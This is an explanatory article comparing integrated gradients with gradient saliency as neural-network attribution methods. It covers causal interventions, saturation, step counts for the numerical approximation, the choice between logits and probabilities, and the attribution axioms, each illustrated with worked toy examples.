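# Integrated Gradients and Gradient Saliency: What Each Says About Causes Inside a Neural Network

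## Attribution, gradients and interventions

Integrated gradients (IG) and gradient saliency score each input of a neural network by how much it contributes to the network's output. Both use the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Gradient saliency takes the gradient only at the actual input, while IG averages it along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. Researchers apply both methods to image classifiers and language models, and to the internal parts of networks as well as their inputs.

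A trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Its input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries of the vectors (embeddings) that represent the words of a sentence. Its output is one or more scores, perhaps one for "dog" and another for "cat". We write $F(x)$ for one of these scores, where $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ is the list of features. The network computes many intermediate numbers between the features and the score. A unit is any internal variable, such as a neuron, that can receive a score of its own.

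### The attribution problem

Attributing an output means determining how much of it each feature is responsible for. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$. They argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image network, they use a black image as the baseline to represent that absence. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, likewise argue that it is meaningless to ask how far a feature is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should have been instead.

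A linear model leaves little ambiguity about attribution. If $F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the baseline is zero, the first feature contributes $3x_1$ and the second contributes $-2x_2$.

A single hidden unit can make attribution ambiguous. Suppose the unit computes $h = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, which is zero until the features sum to more than 4, and the output is $F = x_1 + 2h$. At the input $(2, 3)$, the unit's value is 1 and the output is 4. At the baseline $(0, 0)$, both are 0. Two of the four points belong to $x_1$, which feeds directly into the output. The other two come through the hidden unit, and neither feature is large enough to activate it alone, so the arithmetic does not determine how to divide those two points between the features.

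### Gradient saliency and gradient × input

The partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes per unit of change in feature $i$, with the other features held fixed. In the toy network at $(2, 3)$, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 (0.1 directly and 0.2 through the hidden unit), so the derivative is 3. The derivative for $x_2$, which acts only through the hidden unit, is 2. The gradient is the list of all $n$ derivatives. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, however many features there are.

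Gradients were used to explain other classifiers before they were used to explain deep networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) explains single predictions, at a time when most methods ranked features for a whole dataset. It defines the "explanation vector" of an input as the local gradient of the model's probability for a class. The sign of each entry indicates whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size indicates how strongly.

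Their most serious test came from drug discovery. They trained a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 compounds outside the training set and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to promote mutations ranked near the top, while five with a known detoxifying effect had a mean rank of 138. The vectors also reflected a local exception: epoxides generally make a compound mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the epoxide gradient was just below zero for almost all the steroids and positive for almost all the others.

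Baehrens and colleagues also recognised that the gradient can be zero for a feature on which the classification depends. This happens at the centre of a cluster of data, where the probability of a class peaks. Second derivatives can still identify the feature there, but not a direction. They conceded that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat over a whole region.

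Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to deep image classifiers, under the name "class saliency map". They reasoned from the linear case. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. They took the absolute value of each entry, and for colour images the largest value across the colour channels, which gave one number per pixel. In the present notation, and keeping the sign, gradient saliency is

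$$\text{saliency}_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

As evidence, they used the maps to locate objects in the localisation part of a 2013 image-recognition challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than image labels. That is respectable for a network trained without object positions, and it suggests that steep gradients tend to fall on the object. It is only weak evidence that a pixel with twice the gradient contributes twice as much.

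A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

People debug linear models by looking at each coefficient times the value it multiplies. Sundararajan and colleagues use this practice to motivate multiplying the gradient by the input in a deep network, where the gradient takes the place of the coefficients. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that the multiplication substantially improves saliency maps. It also gave a more exact interpretation of the product, as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. The estimate uses the slope at the actual input and assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature goes to zero.

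### Interventions and causal effects

Whether that estimate is good is a causal question, and we can check it in a neural network by intervening. An intervention sets a feature or unit to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines its value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces the chosen variable's mechanism with a constant. A neural network fits the definition of a causal model without any idealising, because its weights and activation functions are the mechanisms.

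The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between the output with it and the output without it. When the intervention sets a single feature or unit to its baseline value, this difference is the ablation effect. In the toy network, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 0, and setting only $x_2$ to 0 lowers it from 4 to 2.

| At the input (2, 3), baseline (0, 0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
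|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 |
| Ablation effect | 4 | 2 |

Gradient × input overestimates the effect of both features because it uses slopes that hold only while the hidden unit is on, and the unit switches off once $x_1$ falls to 1 or $x_2$ falls to 2. The ablation effects are exact, but they add up to 6, while the output changes by only 4 between baseline and input. Removing either feature switches the hidden unit off, so the unit's contribution of 2 is counted in full for both features. IG scores always add up to the whole change in output, here 4, and the claim that IG carries a causal guarantee is based on that property.

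Causal effects are easier to measure in a neural network than in most settings, because one can run the same input twice, with and without an intervention. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug, and has to infer the drug's effect by comparing groups. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which unobserved variables are not a problem. According to the paper, the hard part is finding causal regularities that a person can understand among millions of low-level facts, all of which can be inspected.

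Sources differ on whether a plain gradient is a causal quantity. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on training networks to match a causal model, holds that gradient-based attribution methods "generally do measure causal properties". The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* warn students that high attribution is correlation rather than causation, and that they should always confirm it by intervening. For example, if the scores pick out "France" in a prompt about capitals, a student can change it to "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

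"Correlation" seems the wrong word here, because a gradient gives the exact effect, per unit of change, of a small enough intervention on the input, without any comparison across a dataset. But replacing one country with another is a large change, and the gradient at the original prompt is no guarantee of its effect. The advice to check is therefore sound, though the reason given in the notes is not quite right.

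### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from a patient's readings whether the patient has an infection. Entering a higher temperature raises the network's infection score, so the temperature reading is a cause of the output. But in the patient, the infection causes the fever, and cooling the patient down does not cure the infection.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers given to the algorithm. An analyst can change the numbers without changing the object, and the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues say they are not talking about causal relations "in the real world outside the computer".

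Even inside a computer, a feature can correlate with a function's output without affecting it. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are always equal in the data, $x_2$ predicts the output perfectly, but changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed doesn't change the output.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort measures of importance by what a score of zero would mean. They place saliency maps and IG under functional relevance, which depends only on the prediction function, not on how the data arose. The weakest form of functional irrelevance is a zero derivative at one point. A stronger form is that the function ignores the feature throughout a neighbourhood, and the strongest is that it ignores the feature everywhere. The strongest condition implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. In the toy network, for example, the derivative for $x_2$ is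 zero at the baseline, yet $x_2$ matters at $(2, 3)$. They define causal relevance separately, as whether intervening on the real feature would change the real response. Learning this from data requires something extra, such as an experiment that assigns the feature's value at random.

In the study of mutagenic compounds, aromatic nitrosamine was the only known mutagenic group that did not rank near the top, coming 81st of 142. Too few compounds in the training data contained it, so the classifier had learned almost nothing about it. The low gradient accurately reflected the classifier, but it would have misled a chemist who took it as a fact about DNA. Any causal guarantees that IG and gradient saliency provide apply only to causes inside the model.

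### Probes and interchange interventions

The formulas for features also apply to hidden units if we treat the values in some layer as the features and the rest of the network as the function. Attribution then becomes an alternative to other methods of studying what goes on inside a network, and the most relevant here are probes and interchange interventions.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal representation. For example, they might collect the hidden vectors that a language model computes for several thousand words and train a classifier to predict from each vector whether the word is a noun. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method, which has been prominent in the study of language models, in *Probing Classifiers*. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing between 2016 and 2019 produced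 a rich catalogue of the information present in network activations. However, Potts (2021) stresses in *Causal abstractions of neural networks* that a successful probe does not establish that the information causally affects the network's behaviour.

An interchange intervention replaces the value of a unit, or group of units, with the value it takes on another input. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some internal location holds the sum of the first two. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the value at that location. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), where the output would normally be 6, but replaces the value at that location with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. One match is evidence for the hypothesis, and a match for every pair of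 inputs shows that the location plays the role of that sum. Researchers also call the operation activation patching, and Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that several related techniques use the same interventional logic.

Gradient saliency exactly measures one kind of causal effect in the network, the effect of an infinitesimal change to the actual input. IG covers the whole change from baseline to input, but still reduces each feature's or unit's contribution to one number. What does IG guarantee about causes that a plain gradient does not, and how much of a unit's role does that number fail to capture?

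## How integrated gradients is computed, and where it departs from the plain gradient

IG takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the feature moves. For feature $i$, with input $x$ and baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

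$\alpha$ marks a position on the line. At 0 the network receives the baseline, at 1 it receives the input, and at 0.5 every feature is halfway between its two values. If the baseline is a black image, increasing $\alpha$ brightens the photograph. The derivative inside the integral is the one that gradient saliency uses, taken at each point on the line. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its average, because the interval has length 1. Multiplying by the factor in front converts this average rate into an amount of output.

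We can compute IG by hand for the toy network from the previous section, $F = x_1 + 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, the features sum to $5\alpha$, so the hidden unit switches on at $\alpha = 0.8$. The derivative for $x_1$ is 1 before that point and 3 after it, which averages 1.4, so its score is $2 \times 1.4 = 2.8$. The derivative for $x_2$ is 0 and then 2, which averages 0.4, so its score is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. The scores sum to 4, the whole change in output. The hidden unit contributes 2 of that 4, and IG assigns 0.8 of its contribution to $x_1$ and 1.2 to $x_2$, in proportion to how far each feature moved. The ablation effects were 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so an IG score is generally not how much the output would drop if we removed that feature alone.

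### Why the scores add up

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness: the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof treats the output along the line as a function of one variable, $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. As $\alpha$ grows, every feature moves at once, feature $i$ at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

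$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, each term of the sum becomes the IG score of one feature. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof requires $F$ to be continuous, and its partial derivatives to be continuous except on a set of points of measure zero. A ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, has no derivative at zero, but a few such points along the line don't change the integral. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet the condition.

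The argument holds for any smooth path from baseline to input, not just a straight line. Completeness therefore fixes the sum of the scores, though the individual scores may differ between paths. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly the output itself, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing such a baseline. Gradient × input does not satisfy completeness. In the toy network its scores were 6 and 6, three times the change they were supposed to explain.

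### The algorithm

For most networks nobody can work out the integral exactly, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ points on the line:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class, and choose a baseline.
2. Form $m$ interpolated inputs, $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \ldots, m$.
3. Run the network on each one and backpropagate to get the gradient of the chosen output.
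4. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's change, $x_i - x_i'$.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If they differ too much, increase $m$ and start again.

In one line, the approximation is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

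The procedure computes $m$ gradients, which can run in batches, without changing the network. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because the network was highly nonlinear.

The check in the last step can also expose programming errors. A course notebook on IG by Potts (2022) includes a short teaching version of the loop with a misplaced bracket, so the code adds $k/m$ to the baseline before multiplying by the change. This makes no difference with the notebook's baseline of zero, but with another baseline the code would take gradients at the wrong points, and the total would usually fail the check.

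With text, the interpolation runs between embedding vectors, and a point halfway between two of them may not correspond to any word. Each word then has hundreds of scores, one per entry of its vector. Adding them up gives one score per word and preserves the total. Some researchers instead use the length of the vector of scores. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) ranks the words in medical questions this way. Lengths are never negative, so the ranking does not distinguish words that raised the output from words that lowered it, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

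### Saturation

IG and the plain gradient can differ even when a function has only one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises with slope 1 from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(1) = 1$ and then stays flat. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Between the baseline and the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and IG is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This flattening of the output is called saturation, and it leaves a near-zero gradient for a feature that mattered.

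The numerical sum is close to 1 but may not equal it. With ten steps, the algorithm takes the slope at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six (at $x = 1$ the ReLU is at its corner, and we take its derivative there as 0), so the score is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. With a hundred steps, 49 points have slope 1 and the score is 0.98. Using ten midpoints instead, at 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9, puts five points on each side of the corner and gives exactly 1.

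A sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, flattens gradually. Let $F = \text{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, with the input at $(4, 4)$ and the baseline at $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.9997 at the input. The slope at the input is only 0.000335, so gradient × input gives each feature about 0.0013. Together, the two scores account for about half a percent of the rise. IG gives each feature about 0.25. We can find this without computing the integral, because the features enter the function in the same way and move the same distance, so they share the change equally.

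Each method gives the two features equal scores here, and only the size of the gradient scores is wrong. But saturation can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose we add a third term, $0.01x_3$, with $x_3 = 1$ and a baseline of 0. Its score is 0.01 under either method, which is far below the scores of the other two features for IG and well above them for gradient × input.

Trained networks also saturate. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner of the main IG paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave to its top class. The curve flattened for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. They suspected that this results from successful training, because once the network has learned a feature well, the input lies far from the boundary between classes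 and small changes no longer matter.

One of their photographs was of a reflex camera, and the steepest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score from 0.994 to 0.997, so the high score did not depend on them. They also compared the methods on 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. In 82 of them, IG put a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the gradient did, by 8.4 percentage points on average. The advantage is modest, and the box is an imperfect standard because a classifier may well use the background.

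The same paper gives a more striking example from a language model. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. IG assigned 0.66 to "more", and the scores of the four words summed to 0.5322. The four gradients were all at most 0.0054 in magnitude, and the one for "more" was slightly negative.

### How many steps are enough

In the one-feature ReLU example, increasing the number of steps tenfold reduced the error from 0.2 to 0.02. An error proportional to $1/m$ is typical of sums that use only one end of each interval. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a paper on a variant of IG, also found that the gap in the total roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled.

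The size of the initial error depends on the network. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured it for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs. The total differed from the true change in output by 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 7% with 128, so even 128 steps were too few to meet the 5% standard. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applied a related method, which scores paths through a network, to 1,012 images and found an error below 1% even with eight steps, the fewest it tried. A fixed number of steps therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate total, and the total still needs to be checked.

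Passing the check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because errors in the scores can cancel. If one pixel's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the total is still right. Swain and Singhi point out that the error in the total is only a lower bound on the error in the scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error in the scores directly. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between one corner and the next, so they located every corner on the line and computed IG exactly, piece by piece. They then computed the usual approximation for three image classifiers. Even with enough steps for the total to match, the individual scores were off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average.

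Exact computation took about 2,600 gradients per image for the smallest of these networks and 14,000 for the largest. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact scores to find out how many steps the approximation needs. Summing at the left end of each interval required between 137 and 269 steps on average to reach an error of 5%, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left-end and right-end sums, required between 92 and 223. It was worse on some individual images, but they recommend it as the default. In the sigmoid example, the true score for each feature is 0.2498. Ten right-endpoint steps give 0.20, while the trapezoidal rule gives 0.2498 with one more gradient.

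Exact scores are rarely available, so the practical alternative is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of an Earth-system model, reports both the gap in the total and the correlation between the scores at $m$ and $2m$ steps. The gap in the total would reveal an error that scales all the scores alike, which the correlation does not detect.

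A stable ranking of features does not show that their scores are accurate. Achara and colleagues tested this on four artificial medical questions using Expected Gradients, a version of IG that samples baselines and points on the line at random. Taking more samples barely changed the ranking of the words, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the scores differed by 16% and their total missed the target by 0.065 on an output that runs from 0 to 1. On the same questions, ordinary IG with a denser set of points and a matched prompt as the baseline reduced the gap to below 0.00002. A user who wants only the most important words might accept the version that takes less computation, but should not read its scores as amounts.

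Several researchers have tried to get more accuracy from fewer gradients. Swain and Singhi place the points where the gradient changes fastest, which for InceptionV3 is at about a tenth of full brightness, where the image becomes visible to the network. This cut the error from 71% to 40% with 16 steps but made almost no difference with 128. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proves for a single-layer network that the sum converges faster if a smooth curve replaces the ReLU's corner, though the scores then describe the smoothed network. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, build a network for graphs entirely from polynomials. With $L$ of its nonlinear blocks, the derivative along the line is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre integration handles it exactly with $2^{L-1}$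 points, so three blocks need only four gradients. This method requires training such a network first.

### When one gradient is enough

IG and gradient × input agree whenever the baseline is zero and the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. This is true of any linear function. If $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so both methods give $w_i x_i$. Neither method attributes the constant $b$ to a feature, and it cancels in $F(x) - F(0)$.

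A less obvious case is a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds to its weighted sums. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that here too a single gradient gives IG exactly. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and the same goes for a weighted sum with no constant. Scaling the input of the whole network by a positive number $\alpha$ therefore scales its output by $\alpha$:

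$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and cancelling $\alpha$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. With a zero baseline, the points $\alpha x$ are exactly the points on the line. The average gradient is then the gradient at the input, and

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The network can still be highly nonlinear, since its slopes can differ between directions as long as they stay constant along each ray from the origin. The proof also covers max pooling, average pooling and convolutions. If scaling the input by $\alpha$ instead scales the output by $\alpha^k$, IG is gradient × input divided by $k$. For the product $x_1 x_2$, where $k = 2$, gradient × input gives each feature the full product and IG gives each feature half.

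In the toy network, the bias is the $-4$ inside the hidden unit. Without it, the output at $(2, 3)$ would be 12, and the gradient × input scores of 6 and 6 would be exactly right. The flat part of the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ likewise comes from its constants.

Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers with and without bias terms and compared gradient × input with a numerical approximation of IG. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

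| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference between the methods, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

In ordinary networks, gradient × input approximates IG poorly, and in these three architectures the biases account for nearly all of the difference. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The saved computation matters most to developers who compute attributions during training to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues cite a report that using IG this way made training thirty times slower.

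The result holds only for a baseline of zero, and a network without biases must output zero when its input is zero, which may not suit the task. The result also requires every layer's output to scale with its input. Most language models are transformers, and the softmax in their attention layers does not scale this way, so removing their biases would not make the two methods agree.

### Which output to explain

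A classifier has several outputs that could serve as $F$. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_C$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. In the sigmoid example, the logit is $x_1 + x_2$. If we explain the logit instead of the probability, the function is linear, and IG and gradient × input both give each feature 4, so their disagreement came entirely from the sigmoid. In deep networks, the flattening can also arise earlier. In the 2016 experiments with scaled photographs, the logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too.

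The two outputs also answer different questions. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, differentiate the softmax, which gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

The bracket compares a feature's effect on the logit of class $c$ with its average effect on all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. If a bright patch of sky raises every logit by 3, it counts as evidence for a dog in an attribution of the "dog" logit, even though the probability of "dog" hasn't changed. Two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logits, and therefore very different logit attributions.

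Lerma and Lucas conclude that IG should be applied to probabilities. Plain gradients often do better with logits, because the gradient of a probability vanishes when the network is confident, but IG also collects gradients from the part of the line where the network is not yet confident. Contrary to what Lerma and Lucas say, IG stays independent of the network's internal design when applied to logits, because logits are a function of the input and two networks that compute the same logits get the same scores. They do show that a logit carries a component that has no bearing on the classification. Taking the difference between two logits removes this component, because anything added to both cancels out.

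The evidence on which output works better is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better when they explained logits, contrary to the advice of Lerma and Lucas. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still under debate. It considers Grad-CAM, which builds coarse heat maps from gradients in a late layer, and proves that using the probability amounts to subtracting the other classes' maps from the target class's map. A user who wants to know why the network chose "boxer" over the other breeds probably wants that subtraction, but the logit is better for finding out what raised the "boxer" score at all.

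The user must also choose which class to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the highest-scoring class, which suits the question of why the network gave its answer. When that answer is wrong, it helps to compute attributions for the true class too. In the 2016 paper they did this for two misclassified photographs. One contained two objects, and the attributions for each label fell on the matching object, so they suspected that the network had recognised both but ranked them badly. In the other, the network took a cricket for a mantis, and the attributions for both labels highlighted the cricket. They judged this the more serious fault because the network seemed to have trouble recognising a mantis at all.

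Potts's notebook has a similar case in text. A small classifier labelled the sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive, though the correct label was neutral. For the predicted class, IG gave "best" a score of 0.43 and no other word or punctuation mark more than 0.05. The classifier's input was only word counts, with common words such as "no" and "for" removed, so it could not recognise the idiom "for the best".

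## What the axioms prove

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. In the toy network, scores of 4 and 0 would satisfy it as well as IG's 2.8 and 1.2. One way to compare attribution methods by experiment is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test of this kind that showed whether a bad result was due to the attribution method, the model's behavior, or the unnatural images that the test produces. So they used axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have.

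The proof that IG has these properties is easy. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is, in effect, the only method that has them. That claim was wrong as stated, and correct versions appeared only in 2023.

### Five axioms and six methods

Besides completeness, the argument uses five axioms:

- *Sensitivity (a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 from a baseline of 0, $x$ must get some credit.
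- *Sensitivity (b)*: a feature on which the function does not depend scores zero. For $F = x_1$, the score of $x_2$ is zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. It makes no difference whether a network computes $2x$ or $x + x$.
- *Linearity*: the scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. In the toy network, $F = x_1 + 2h$, and adding the IG scores for $x_1$, (2, 0), to twice those for $h$, (0.4, 0.6), gives (2.8, 1.2).
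- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. For $\text{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ at (4, 4) from (0, 0), each feature gets half.

IG satisfies all five. It uses only the function's derivatives, which do not depend on how the network is built. These derivatives are zero for any feature the function ignores, and the derivative of a sum of functions is the sum of their derivatives. If two interchangeable features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they stay equal along the line, so their derivatives match at every point. IG also satisfies sensitivity (a) because it multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change, so features that do not change score zero. If only one feature changes, then by completeness its score is the whole difference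 in output.

The 2017 paper compared IG with other methods that work backwards from the output. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in *Not Just A Black Box*, compares each unit's value with its value on the baseline and passes credit back according to the differences. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, roughly in proportion to what each one contributed. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the change in the output when a feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

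| | Gradient | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT | LRP | Shapley value | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | no | yes | depends on version | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity (a) | no | no | yes | depends on version | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | yes | yes | no | depends on version | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
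| Symmetry preservation | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

A "no" means that the method violates the axiom in at least one network, though it may satisfy it in others. For example, gradient × input satisfies completeness in ReLU networks without biases, where it equals IG and one common version of LRP.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) has a larger table that differs from this one in several places. Gradient methods satisfy symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values always have equal derivatives, but the survey does not list them as doing so. It lists DeepLIFT as satisfying sensitivity (b) and symmetry, but a counterexample below shows that DeepLIFT satisfies neither.

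Gradient × input and IG differ in only two rows of the table. Both differences arise because the slope can change between the baseline and the input.

The Shapley column assumes that a missing feature takes its baseline value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that another popular version breaks several axioms. That version handles missing features by averaging the model's output over the training examples that share the known values. Suppose a model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$, and the only training example with $x = 5$ also has $y = 5$. Knowing $x = 5$ then determines $y$, so the two features get equal scores of about 11. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten features, this version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

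### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT handles saturation by replacing each unit's derivative with a discrete gradient, which is the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in what goes into it. This step is large enough to cross flat regions, where the derivative is near zero. DeepLIFT then multiplies the discrete gradients backwards through the network, as backpropagation multiplies derivatives. But the chain rule doesn't hold for discrete gradients in general, so the result can depend on which intermediate steps the network uses to compute the same function.

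The appendix of the 2017 paper contains a pair of networks that demonstrates this:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1. Neither is positive there, so both networks output zero, and $f$ and $g$ are the same function. The output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

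In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the discrete gradient is ½. DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $-1 \times \tfrac12 = -0.5$. In $g$, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the discrete gradient is 1. But the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by only 2 while $x_1$ rises by 3, so the score for $x_1$ is also multiplied by ⅔. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because in both the output starts to rise halfway along the line.

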